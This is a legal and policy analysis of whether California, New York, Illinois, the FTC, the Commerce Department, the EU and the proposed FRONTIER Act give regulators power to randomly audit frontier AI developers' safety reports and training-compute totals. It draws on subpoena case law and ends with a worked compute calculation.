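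The Eleventh Circuit also noted that a federal trial court in Washington, in *Adair v. Rose Law Firm* (1994), had strongly criticized *Burlington Northern* for imposing limits found in neither the Act's text nor its legislative history. In the housing case, Judge Mills cited *Morton Salt* for the view that an inspector general may begin an audit just to make sure nobody is breaking the law. He distinguished the railroad audits, which were part of a long-term plan, from the housing case, in which the inspector general suspected one owner of diverting project money. In *University of Medicine and Dentistry of New Jersey v. Corrigan* (2003), the Third Circuit enforced a subpoena in a program of Medicare audits, for much the same reason Dennis gave about copying an agency's methods.

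The District of Columbia Circuit took the narrower view of inspectors general's authority in *Truckers United for Safety v. Mead* (2001). The Department of Transportation's Office of Motor Carriers had begun reviewing several trucking companies' record keeping to enforce safety rules. According to Chief Judge Edwards, the department's inspector general then joined in to get the companies' records through his purported power of search and seizure.

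The Department of Transportation inspector general's officials obtained search warrants and seized documents, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade publication. He did not use subpoenas. The court held on June 5, 2001 that he had exceeded his authority by launching criminal investigations of five companies, according to Transport Topics' *Court Restricts DOT IG in Trucking Investigations*. The opinion said he had "involved himself in a routine agency investigation" into whether individual companies were complying with safety rules, according to Truck News' *Court* (2001).

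A warrant normally requires probable cause, and a random audit would have far less than that behind it. The inspector general lost despite the warrants, because evidence against a company does not give an official a power that his statute withholds.

Congress can grant the missing power, and it may already have done so here. In 1999, after the searches, it passed the Motor Carrier Safety Improvement Act. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had held in *Truckers United for Safety v. Mead* (2000) that the act authorized the inspector general to investigate truckers' compliance with safety rules. The Sixth Circuit later upheld the same inspector general's authority to conduct criminal investigations of companies his department regulates, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision, according to the Department of Transportation's *DOT Litigation News*.

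### How Congress grants and withdraws audit power

These disputes arose because the Inspector General Act refers to audits in general terms. Congress has been more explicit in tax law. Section 7602 of the tax code, the provision at issue in *Powell*, lets the IRS check the correctness of "any return", including one that looks accurate. Courts have also allowed summonses for returns the IRS chose at random for research.

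Section 7602 requires suspicion in one narrow case. In 1998 Congress barred the IRS from examining a taxpayer's lifestyle and general finances for signs of hidden income unless the agency already has a reasonable indication that such income is likely. A legislature can therefore allow routine checks of a report and still require a reason for more intrusive methods.

The closest statutory model for auditing technical self-reports comes from energy law. After the oil shortages of 1973 and 1974, Congress wanted to know whether it could trust the energy companies' own figures. In the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, it authorized the Comptroller General, who heads the congressional audit office now called the Government Accountability Office, to conduct "verification examinations" (42 U.S.C. § 6381 and following). The Act defines these as examinations the Comptroller General considers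 necessary to assess whether reported information is accurate, reliable and adequate.

The Comptroller General may examine companies that must submit energy information to certain federal agencies. He may also examine energy producers and distributors above the retail level that gave information to an agency voluntarily, if he determines that an agency has used or considered it. He may issue subpoenas, and a congressional committee responsible for energy can require him to conduct an examination. The statute does not require him to suspect that a figure is false before he examines a company.

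This wording would have avoided most of the argument in *Burlington Northern*. It names the official, gives him subpoena power and defines the purpose of the examination as checking the accuracy of reports. A legislature could write a similar provision for training compute and safety tests. The part about voluntary information would be especially useful, because a regulator may rely on published test results that no law required the developer to produce.

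Congress moved in the other direction on campaign finance. Political committees report the money they raise and spend to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). In the 1970s the FEC had a general power to audit those reports from time to time, and it selected some committees at random from a pool that included those of sitting members of Congress.

Congress ended this practice in the Federal Election Campaign Act Amendments of 1979, enacted in January 1980. Before an audit, the FEC must now review a committee's reports internally and measure them against thresholds for substantial compliance. Four of its six commissioners must then vote for the audit. In the 1990s the FEC asked Congress to restore random audits, but Congress did not do so.

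Separate laws still require the FEC to audit every presidential campaign that accepts public money, so Congress did not reject all audits without suspicion. For other committees, it wanted the FEC to find a reason in the committee's own reports before auditing.

The FEC could not rely on *Morton Salt* alone to resume its random audits of political committees, because it also needs a statute that lets it select committees at random, and Congress removed that power. A court would treat a similar restriction in an AI law the same way.

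### Whether courts accept an agency's reading of its own powers

Most statutes are less clear than the energy provisions, so an agency will often have to argue that general words such as "investigate" or "enforce" include routine audits. Judges accept much of what an agency says at the subpoena stage, but they usually decide for themselves whether the statute gives the agency subpoena power.

In *Burlington Northern*, the Fifth Circuit treated the scope of the inspector general's subpoena power as a question of law and reviewed it afresh, deferring to the trial judge only on the facts about the audit's purpose. The court found support in a 1989 memorandum from the Department of Justice's Office of Legal Counsel, which went against the inspector general's reading of his own powers. The memorandum had concluded that inspectors general could oversee regulatory investigations but generally could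 not conduct them.

Under *Endicott Johnson* and *Oklahoma Press*, an agency can normally see the records before a court decides whether the underlying law covers the company. A developer can argue immediately that an office has no subpoena power, but it may have to wait to argue that the law does not cover it.

For forty years, a separate doctrine also favored agencies. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that federal judges must use their own judgment about whether an agency has stayed within its statutory authority. They may find the agency's view persuasive, but they may not adopt it simply because the statute is ambiguous.

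*Loper Bright* probably changes little about whether an official has subpoena power, because the Fifth Circuit was already deciding that question independently while *Chevron* was in force. But a federal agency with a vague statute can no longer win by falling back on the argument that the statute can reasonably be read to allow random audits.

A developer could make the broader but weaker argument that *Loper Bright* requires a judge to decide coverage before enforcing a subpoena. *Endicott Johnson* was decided four decades before *Chevron*, and it concerns when a court should decide coverage. Letting an agency see the records first does not commit the court to the agency's view of the law, since the developer can still contest coverage if the agency later tries to punish it.

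Under *Loper Bright*, a statute can also deliberately give an agency discretion, and the court must then determine how far that discretion extends. The Inspector General Act, for example, authorizes investigations that are "in the judgment of the Inspector General, necessary or desirable". The Fifth Circuit relied on those words in *Winters Ranch* when it let the inspector general design his own sample, though it had earlier set an outer limit on the same discretion in *Burlington Northern*. A legislature that wants random audits could likewise state in the statute that the regulator may check reports without cause, and let the regulator decide how many to check each year.

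*Loper Bright* interpreted the federal Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies. The decision does not control how state courts read the powers that California, New York and Illinois have given their own officials.

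## Which regulators could audit frontier AI developers

As of December 2026, California's attorney general has the strongest claim to run random audits of AI developers' safety reports. The Federal Trade Commission could do something similar using its power to order special reports. In New York and Illinois, the offices that receive the reports probably could not run random audits, while the attorneys general have partial or conditional powers. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would give federal officials much of this power over the largest developers, but as introduced it would take most of it away from the states.

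### California

SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large frontier developer, such as making a false statement about catastrophic risk or departing from its own safety framework. The penalty can be recovered only in a civil action "brought only by the Attorney General". Because SB 53 contains no subpoena clause, the attorney general has to use an older and broader law to find out whether a violation has happened.

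Section 11180 of California's Government Code lets "the head of each department" investigate "subjects under the jurisdiction of the department", as well as violations of law. Section 11181 lets them subpoena papers "pertinent or material" to the investigation. The attorney general heads the state's Department of Justice, and an attorney general used this power to issue the subpoenas in *Brovelli*, the case in which California adopted the federal rule on suspicion.

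Section 11180 probably authorizes the attorney general to audit a large developer's report at random. SB 53 gives the attorney general authority over the report's accuracy, and section 11180 does not require a complaint or an incident first. A developer's best counterargument is that an "investigation" examines a particular event, while a standing audit program is supervision, which the legislature would have assigned expressly. A similar argument won in *Burlington Northern*, but the inspector general in that case was taking over another office's work, and no other office in California enforces SB 53.

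The attorney general's position is weaker against a smaller frontier developer. Such a company must publish a transparency report with each new model and must not lie in it. But SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers, so the attorney general would have to rely on the state's unfair-competition law, which lets the state sue over business practices that other laws forbid.

The Office of Emergency Services holds the reports but has a doubtful claim to the records behind them. The Government Code gives its director the powers of an agency head, so the director may well qualify as the head of a "department" under section 11180. But SB 53 gives the office a limited job, which is to set up the reporting channels, review incident reports and publish yearly totals. A developer could argue that whether a quarterly summary is true is outside the office's jurisdiction, since the legislature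 left enforcement to someone else.

The Office of Emergency Services could pick a filing at random, and the attorney general could demand the logs behind it. But SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict summaries about internal models to personnel with a specific need to know, which complicates this arrangement. The attorney general can avoid the problem by choosing a company and a quarter at random, then subpoenaing both the summary and the logs from the developer. The Government Code makes it a misdemeanor for an officer to divulge confidential business information from subpoenaed papers, except in certain proceedings, which partly addresses developers' concerns about trade secrets.

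### New York

New York divides the work similarly. The new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the filings, and the attorney general sues for penalties under the RAISE Act.

The department's superintendent can subpoena records under the Financial Services Law. The legislature wrote that power mainly for banks, insurers and financial fraud, while the RAISE Act belongs to the General Business Law. A developer could therefore argue that putting the AI office inside the department did not extend the superintendent's subpoena power to AI companies. The department examines banks regularly because the Banking Law requires it to. Without a similar provision for AI developers, the AI office's authority to audit them at random is doubtful. The office can require more information in a developer's disclosure statement, but that information would still be self-reported.

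The attorney general has clearer subpoena powers, but each has a condition. Section 63(12) of the Executive Law allows a suit against a business that commits "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts", and subpoenas "in connection with any such proposed application" to a court. An attorney general who has picked a company at random is not yet proposing to sue it. New York's factual-basis rule further weakens the case for such a subpoena, and a court would probably refuse to enforce it.

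Section 63(8) of the same law is more promising, though still doubtful. With the governor's approval, the attorney general may inquire into "matters concerning the public peace, public safety and public justice" and subpoena papers for the inquiry. The section does not mention a violation, and a report about the risk of mass casualties plainly concerns public safety. The factual-basis rule could still apply. The state might try to meet it with evidence about the industry, such as known incidents at several developers, instead of evidence about the company selected at random. A court may or may not accept that.

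### Illinois

SB 315 requires every large developer to hire an independent verifier each year from 2028, so the state will not need random audits to ensure that each of these developers is checked. It may still want random audits to check the verifiers, since developers choose and pay them.

To audit a developer's disclosures through the verifier's work, the state would need the verifier's working papers, meaning its notes, test results and copies of the developer's records. SB 315 gives the Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general only a redacted report. The agency could ask for the papers, but its right to receive a report does not by itself include the power to compel their production. A random audit by the agency would probably fail the authority test.

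Illinois's Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act lets the state attorney general investigate when he has signs of a violation, or when he believes it "to be in the public interest that an investigation should be made" to find out whether one has occurred. He may then demand a written report under oath, examine records and issue subpoenas "to any person", which could include the verifier. Of the general state powers discussed here, this one most clearly allows an investigation without prior suspicion.

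The Consumer Fraud Act covers only deception in trade or commerce, so it suits a published framework or a transparency report that customers might rely on. A quarterly summary sent confidentially to a state agency is not addressed to customers. A random audit of published claims is therefore probably lawful in Illinois, but the legality of randomly auditing confidential summaries is doubtful. If the verifier is an accounting firm, it might try to withhold its papers under the state's accountant privilege, which protects information that accountants obtain in confidence.

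### The Federal Trade Commission

Under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the FTC may demand reports or written answers "by general or special orders". The Supreme Court upheld this power in *Morton Salt*, a case in which the FTC was checking whether salt producers were obeying an earlier order. In September 2025, the FTC used the power to question seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC did not first have to accuse any of them of breaking the law.

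The same section authorizes the Commission to pick a frontier developer at random and order it to explain how it counted its training compute or to list every test behind a published risk assessment. Federal paperwork law generally requires White House approval before an agency sends identical questions to ten or more companies, but a sample of frontier developers would include fewer than ten.

Section 6(b) is less useful for getting the logs themselves. The FTC has described it as a tool for studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose. When the Commission investigates deception, Congress requires it to use the civil investigative demand procedure in section 20 of the Act. A commissioner must sign each demand under a resolution of the full Commission. In November 2023, the Commission approved a ten-year resolution covering AI products and services so that staff would not need a new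 one for each case.

To issue such a demand, the FTC needs "reason to believe" that the recipient may hold material relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice, which is easier to show than reason to believe that the recipient committed one. But the demand must also state "the nature of the conduct constituting the alleged violation", and the FTC has nothing to allege against a company it picked at random.

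The Federal Trade Commission could describe the conduct under investigation generally, as misleading claims about AI safety. Courts have tolerated general descriptions. In *FTC v. Invention Submission Corp.* (1992), the District of Columbia Circuit let the Commission define the subject of an investigation broadly and enforced its demand for a company's records. A random audit by civil investigative demand is therefore legally doubtful, but a court might uphold it. The Commission would be safer if it sent a section 6(b) order first and demanded logs only from a company whose answers were inconsistent or implausible.

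The FTC's power to act on a falsehood it finds depends on who was misled. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce, which covers a developer that advertises safety tests it never ran. The FTC would find it harder to punish a false summary in a confidential state filing, because the summary deceives only a regulator.

### The Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is worded even more broadly. The 1950 Act lets the president direct industrial production for national defense. Section 705 lets the president, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", obtain information, require reports and inspect a company's "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". Presidents have delegated this power, and the Commerce Department uses it to survey industries that matter for defense.

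The government does not have to suspect the company, but it must meet several other conditions:

- The inquiry must be necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Defense Production Act itself.
- A competent authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry in advance.
- The government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data.
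- The power must still be in force. Congress's 2018 renewal ran to September 30, 2025, so a demand now depends on a later extension or on words in section 705 that preserve it for two years after the Act lapses.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is a doubtful basis for a federal audit of state filings, mainly because the inquiry must serve the Act. Commerce could argue that it needs to know how much computing power American companies have and what their models can do for an adversary, but it would have difficulty arguing that checking a report filed under SB 53 helps administer the Act.

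Commerce would have a stronger legal basis for audits if it collected reports under section 705 and then checked them. In September 2024, it proposed a rule that would have required companies to notify it every quarter if they were planning or running training above 10^26 operations, or owned very large computing clusters. They would then have had 30 days to answer its questions on topics such as cybersecurity, ownership of model weights and safety test results. Because section 705 covers the inspection of records as well as reports, the department could have picked one of these filings at random and asked for the compute logs behind it.

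Commerce proposed the rule to carry out Executive Order 14110 but had not published a final version when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The proposed rule imposed no duties. Section 705 does not depend on the order, so a later administration could propose a similar rule.

### The European Union's direct power

European law is clearer. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request a general-purpose model's documentation from its provider, plus any further information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The Commission must state the purpose and legal basis of its request, but it need not allege a violation. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model, including through its source code, and appoint independent experts. The Office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate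 systemic risks. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it without first getting a court order, which an American agency would normally need. Neither article requires random audits, but the wording of Article 91 would allow the Commission to choose a provider by lot.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of developers' reports, but would not give that official a general subpoena power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026 with four co-sponsors, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It followed the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft the two released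 on June 4, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The information the government could see would depend on the developer's size. The bill measures size by revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, including affiliates.

| Developer | Size | Outside check | What federal officials would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model above 10^26 operations | None | Transparency reports and incident reports |
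| Large | Also revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Yearly audit of compliance with the company's own framework | Also the audit report and quarterly summaries on internal use |
| Very large | Also revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also a licensed independent verifier's assessment, at least every six months | Also the unredacted assessment and supporting materials, on request |

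For very large developers, the bill comes close to authorizing random audits. Section 5(n) requires the developer and its verifier to give the Under Secretary and the U.S. attorney general access to the unredacted assessment and "supporting materials upon request". The officials would not need to give a reason. Both companies must also keep these documents for at least five years. The Under Secretary could pick one of the past year's assessments at random and request its supporting materials the same day.

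A developer might still dispute the meaning of "supporting materials," which the bill does not define. The phrase clearly covers papers that the verifier used in its assessment, but a developer could argue that it excludes test logs the verifier never opened, even though a suspicious auditor might want those logs.

The bill also provides weak enforcement against refusals. It sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for violating any of the subsections it lists, but section 5(n) is not among them. The omission looks like a drafting mistake, because the list does include the subsection that lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, which gives developers nothing to violate. The U.S. attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction ordering the developer to comply, and a developer that disobeyed would be in contempt. The government would therefore have about the same power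 to compel compliance as it has with an ordinary subpoena. The verifier would have more to lose than the developer, because the Under Secretary must revoke its license if it fails to meet its obligations.

Section 5(h) also lets the Under Secretary, "at any time", require a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment, or a licensed verifier to submit one. The Under Secretary must decide that the assessment is necessary to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", to check whether the developer has made recommended corrections, or to monitor significant changes in risk, for instance after an incident. Reproducing findings requires neither an incident nor a suspicion. A developer could argue that an extra assessment isn't "necessary" if the developer was chosen by lottery, but the bill leaves that judgment to the Under Secretary, and the only way to learn how often findings hold up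 is to repeat some that look sound. The daily penalty applies to this subsection.

Reproducing tests is a stronger check than reading papers, because a second team might get a different result. But the bill as written would allow the Under Secretary to accept an assessment from the verifier that did the original work, which would have an interest in confirming its own results. The licensing regulations could require a different firm.

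Large developers below the top tier would face much less federal scrutiny. Their yearly auditor would see all the records reasonably necessary for the audit, but the bill gives federal officials no right to request those records. The bill is also inconsistent about whether officials would get the full audit report. One provision gives them a redacted copy on request, while another requires a developer that redacts any publication to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. Even with the unredacted report, the Under Secretary would have the auditor's conclusions but not the evidence behind them, and the bill would not authorize a random audit of the test logs.

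The Under Secretary must review every incident report and quarterly summary that a developer submits, but that duty does not include the power to compel more records. A company could resist a demand for them on that ground, much as the railroads did when an official's duties were broader than his powers. The bill does let the Under Secretary require extra information in incident reports by regulation, and in the reports that very large developers file after an assessment. The Under Secretary could use that power to obtain some of the evidence through the filings themselves.

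A random check of a quarterly summary might also find a false statement that the bill's ban on knowingly inaccurate statements does not cover. The ban covers the transparency reports that accompany new models, but it does not mention the separate subsection on quarterly summaries. To penalize a false summary, the government would have to argue that it fails to satisfy the duty to submit one.

None of the reports would include total training compute. The registration statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company just below the threshold could still withhold its count. The remaining sections do not fill these gaps. Section 7 requires the Government Accountability Office to study the market for verifiers each year, but does not give it the kind of power to check company figures that Congress gave it for energy data in 1975. Section 8 lets the Commerce Secretary suspend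 work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but does not help the government collect evidence of that risk.

### ARI's plan for government examiners

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that the government do the checking first. Federal examiners would test models and inspect safety practices at every company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI modeled the safety-practice inspections on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks.

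Private verifiers would come in later, and only if the government certified that enough good ones existed. The developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk. At first, the government would examine the company too. In the final phase, the government would assign a second verifier for each type of risk. If the two verifiers reached markedly different results, the regulator would review the difference and might order a for-cause audit. Developers would pay fees into a fund that the regulator runs, so no company would pay its verifiers directly.

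Under ARI's proposal, examinations would mostly follow a schedule rather than a random draw, and incident reports or whistleblowers could prompt extra ones. If the government examines every company anyway, it gains little by selecting companies at random, though a lottery could still help to assign verifiers or choose which tests to repeat. ARI reserves a share of examinations in every phase for the government but does not propose choosing that share at random.

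ARI's plan would give the government a firmer basis for demanding records than the FRONTIER Act would, because a statute that orders examinations of every covered developer directly satisfies the authority test. But the plan is not legislative text, and it does not specify how examiners would compel a developer that refused. It also lets the regulator examine a company's quarterly filing on automated AI research when the filing "warrants further examination". If Congress copied those words, developers would argue that the regulator must first find a reason in the filing to examine it further, which random selection would not provide.

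After Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, ARI criticized it for overriding state safeguards and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill would let members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially, but an employee who knew that a summary was false might have no incident to report. With fewer such tips, the government would have less basis for starting for-cause audits, and audits that don't require suspicion would matter more.

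### Whether federal law will displace the states

No federal statute currently stops California, New York or Illinois from enforcing its AI safety law. The Trump administration set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws through a December 2025 executive order, and in July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a proposed policy statement that federal law can override some of them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such authority. A proposed policy statement would not give a developer a strong reason to refuse a state subpoena.

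Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would forbid states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning safety disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. The word "new" leaves room to argue that duties already in force would survive. The sponsors evidently did not intend that, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets.

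If courts accepted that reading, California's attorney general could no longer audit a developer's compliance with SB 53, because there would be nothing left to enforce. A new state law ordering random audits of AI safety practices would also be unenforceable. The disclosures the bill covers include test results that a developer gives to "any State", so a subpoena based only on such a law would be unenforceable too.

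Section 9 would preserve general state laws that do not target AI developers, along with state rules on how businesses use AI, the protection of minors and the government's own purchases. California could still use section 11180 to investigate unfair competition or a public nuisance, the grounds of its November suit against OpenAI, and Illinois could still use its Consumer Fraud Act. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive federal reports and sue for some penalties. But section 5(n) lets only federal officials see the supporting materials, so a state attorney general who doubted an assessment would have to ask those officials to check them.

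The bill has not advanced in that form since it was introduced and referred to two House committees on the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On November 19, Trahan released a new summary that changes the clause to "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ten days later, she had not released the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. They add that the revision would require audits and disclosures about AI systems that help build new models.

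Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes a federal floor more likely than the original clause. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would set such a floor (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Any bill the current Congress does not pass must be reintroduced in the next. At a December 1 panel, a Utah legislator and EPIC's director both doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The head of a technology trade group expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be. He also wanted lawmakers to decide what an AI audit should measure before requiring one.

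A federal floor would help state auditors only if courts could tell which law was more protective. Suppose California made every large developer subject to random audits while federal law required a yearly private audit. California could argue that its law was stronger because a public official would see the evidence. A developer could reply that the federal audit covered every company every year, while California's lottery might never select it. ARI's blueprint would compare the laws duty by duty. Complying with federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal requirement covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. California's audits would probably survive alongside the federal ones under that test, because an audit by a firm that the developer hires does not serve the same function as a demand from the state.

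## The relevance and burden tests applied to compute and safety records

A regulator with clear power to audit a developer can still face a dispute over which records the developer must produce. The developer can argue that some records are irrelevant to its report or would cost too much to produce. Courts seldom accept either argument when an agency is checking a company's own filing. A state that selected a safety report at random could probably get the test logs behind a claim in it and the records behind a training-compute total. It would have much more trouble getting the model's source code or everything the safety team has written.

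### Relevance when the question is whether a filing is true

A judge cannot decide whether a record is relevant without knowing what the agency wants to find out. In the D.C. Circuit's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Arthur Young & Company* (1978), the agency wanted to know whether a company's filings were true, as a regulator auditing an AI developer's disclosures would.

SCA Services, a waste-disposal company, filed financial statements and other reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In October 1975 the SEC ordered an investigation into whether those filings contained false statements or left out important facts. SEC staff suspected that insiders were looting the company. Among other things, SCA had bought land from its former president through intermediaries, at prices inflated by about $2.5 million.

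In April 1976 the staff subpoenaed SCA's outside auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Young, for 14 categories of documents covering six years, including audit plans, review notes, correspondence and time records. They also wanted any such papers the firm held on 29 other people and entities.

Arthur Young objected that the SEC had to prove the papers relevant, while the trial judge had asked only whether they were "not clearly irrelevant". The D.C. Circuit thought the two tests differed mostly in wording and enforced the subpoena. It accepted that the 14 categories amounted to one set of papers that any audit produces. Those papers could show whether SCA's statements were false and how carefully Arthur Young had checked them.

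The logs behind a developer's safety summary are relevant for the same reason. But the SEC already had signs of false statements, and its inquiry had grown from suspected looting to SCA's finances in general. The court judged the subpoena against that broad inquiry. A random audit starts with a narrower question, such as whether one summary is accurate, so fewer records are relevant. The agency could announce a broader purpose, since the court left the breadth of an investigation largely to the investigators. It would then have to defend a more burdensome demand without any prior suspicion to support it.

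The figures a company uses for its own decisions are also relevant to what it tells outsiders. In the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Texaco, Inc.* (1977), natural gas producers had supplied estimates of their "proved reserves" to a trade association, whose totals the government and the public relied on. The association reported a decline just as federal regulators were reconsidering gas prices. The FTC wanted to know whether producers had understated their reserves to get higher prices, so it also demanded their internal estimates, including those they used to prepare bids for drilling leases.

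In *Texaco*, the trial judge limited the demand to records of proved reserves because the producers had reported nothing else to the association. The full appeals court rejected that limit, with two judges dissenting. If an AI developer publishes a low risk rating but uses a higher one to decide how tightly to guard the model, the decision supports a demand for both ratings.

*Texaco* also weakens the objection that someone else has already checked the report. Another federal agency had spot-audited the reserve figures and found them reasonably reliable for setting prices, but the FTC could still investigate. A developer that had passed a private audit in Illinois would have a similar problem if it cited that audit to resist an inquiry by California.

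### Internal audits as evidence

Companies often resist hardest when an agency asks for records in which they criticize themselves. The Third Circuit's *United States v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation* (1986) involved a demand for nearly 80 percent of a defense contractor's internal audit reports.

In 1983 the Defense Department's inspector general learned that government contract auditors could not see internal audit reports at six of 23 contractor sites. Four contractors then agreed to some access, while Westinghouse and one other company refused. In September 1984 the inspector general subpoenaed every Westinghouse internal audit whose cost the company had partly charged to defense contracts. Some of these audits covered divisions that did no government work, and Westinghouse argued that those audits could not be relevant.

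The Third Circuit disagreed for three reasons. The government had helped pay for the audits. The audits could show how Westinghouse dealt with fraud and waste, which mattered to its fitness as a contractor. And divisions often shared accounting systems, so a flaw in a commercial division could also distort the bills sent to the government.

Only the third reason applies easily to an AI developer that is not a government contractor. If a developer tests all its models with the same software, an internal review of one model that found a fault in that software may be relevant to the published results for another. The regulator should say in its subpoena that it is checking the testing process as well as the individual result. Otherwise the developer can reasonably object that a review of a different model is irrelevant.

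Westinghouse also argued that the inspector general's statute covered only "necessary" information, which sounded stricter than "relevant". The court accepted the inspector general's view of what was necessary as long as the information was relevant to his job. A developer could make a similar argument about the words "pertinent or material" in California's Government Code, but it would probably fail too.

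### How much burden is too much

The company has to prove that a demand is too burdensome, and showing that it is broad is not enough. Courts expect the company to bear some cost. According to a filing published by the FTC (2004), judges have refused to narrow investigative subpoenas unless compliance "threatens to unduly disrupt or seriously hinder normal operations".

Arthur Young had unusually good evidence of the burden of complying with the subpoena. Its staff would have to go through about 2,000 binders and more than 200 correspondence files at over 15 offices, enough paper for a stack more than 275 feet high. The firm estimated the cost at more than $100,000, including $84,000 to copy 420,000 pages at 20 cents each.

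The trial judge had already eased the burden on Arthur Young by having the SEC read the papers where the firm normally kept them. The SEC would also pay to copy anything the firm lent it. The firm did not want to lend its originals, because it needed many of them for a current audit and the SEC had failed to return papers before.

The D.C. Circuit enforced the subpoena anyway, but let the firm ask for reimbursement if its actual costs became unreasonable. It would not order payment in advance because the SEC might copy far fewer pages.

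An AI developer would have a weaker claim to reimbursement than Arthur Young had. The trial judge was lenient partly because Arthur Young was not the main target of the investigation, whereas a developer would be answering for its own report. A cloud company or independent verifier required to produce records about someone else would be closer to Arthur Young's position.

Copying digital logs costs little, so most of the expense would come from reviewing them. Suppose a developer asked five versions of a model 1,000 biology questions, ten times each, producing 50,000 answers. A specialist who could screen 100 answers an hour for dangerous details would need 500 hours. A company with $500 million in revenue would have difficulty showing that this seriously disrupted its business. A small frontier developer might have a better case, especially if the demand came just before a launch, but a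 judge could respond by moving the deadline or reducing the number of answers to be produced.

### Checking a training-compute total

A regulator would mostly need to check a compute total when a company near the 10^26-operation threshold claimed the law did not cover it, though a future rule might also require developers to report the total.

The European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate training compute in its guidelines for AI providers. The first starts from the hardware:

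Operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the training run achieved. Suppose a developer used 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 40 percent utilization. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 operations per second, the figure the Commission uses.

1. At peak speed, 30,000 chips perform about 2.97 × 10^19 operations per second.
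2. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the chips could perform at most about 2.31 × 10^26 operations in that time.
3. At 40 percent utilization, they performed about 9.2 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

At 45 percent utilization, the total would be about 1.04 × 10^26, and the law would cover the developer. The total reaches the 10^26 threshold at about 43.3 percent. The developer would also cross the threshold if it had left 10^25 operations of later fine-tuning out of its count, since adding them would bring the original total to about 1.02 × 10^26. Eight more days of training at 40 percent would also put it over the threshold.

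The second method estimates the number of training operations from the model's size and the amount of data. For many large language models, that number is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 700 billion parameters and 22 trillion tokens would need about 9.2 × 10^25 operations, which matches the hardware estimate. But if the training records showed 24 trillion tokens, the result would be about 1.01 × 10^26, and the auditor would have to find out why the two methods disagreed.

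This shortcut works for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of them, so the auditor needs the number active for each token. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined both methods for the Commission's research service in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Its abstract mentions the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures and the need for standard methods.

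Each number in these calculations points to a small set of records:

| Number to check | Relevant records | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and time | Scheduler logs, which show which jobs ran on which chips; cloud invoices | Missing chips, days or runs |
| Peak speed | Hardware list; number format in the training settings | Wrong speed for the format used |
| Utilization | Tokens processed per second; chip performance counters | Understated utilization |
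| Later training | Logs of fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning runs | Runs left out of the total |
| Parameters and tokens | Model settings; token count at the end of training | Conflict with the hardware estimate |

Utilization needs particular care because a monitoring tool may show chips as busy almost all the time even though they are running at 40 percent of peak speed. Developers also sometimes discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, which can add about a third to the number of operations if they repeat the whole forward pass. The Commission allows providers to leave this repeated work out of their count, but the state statutes do not address it, so two honest engineers could put the same model on opposite sides of the threshold.

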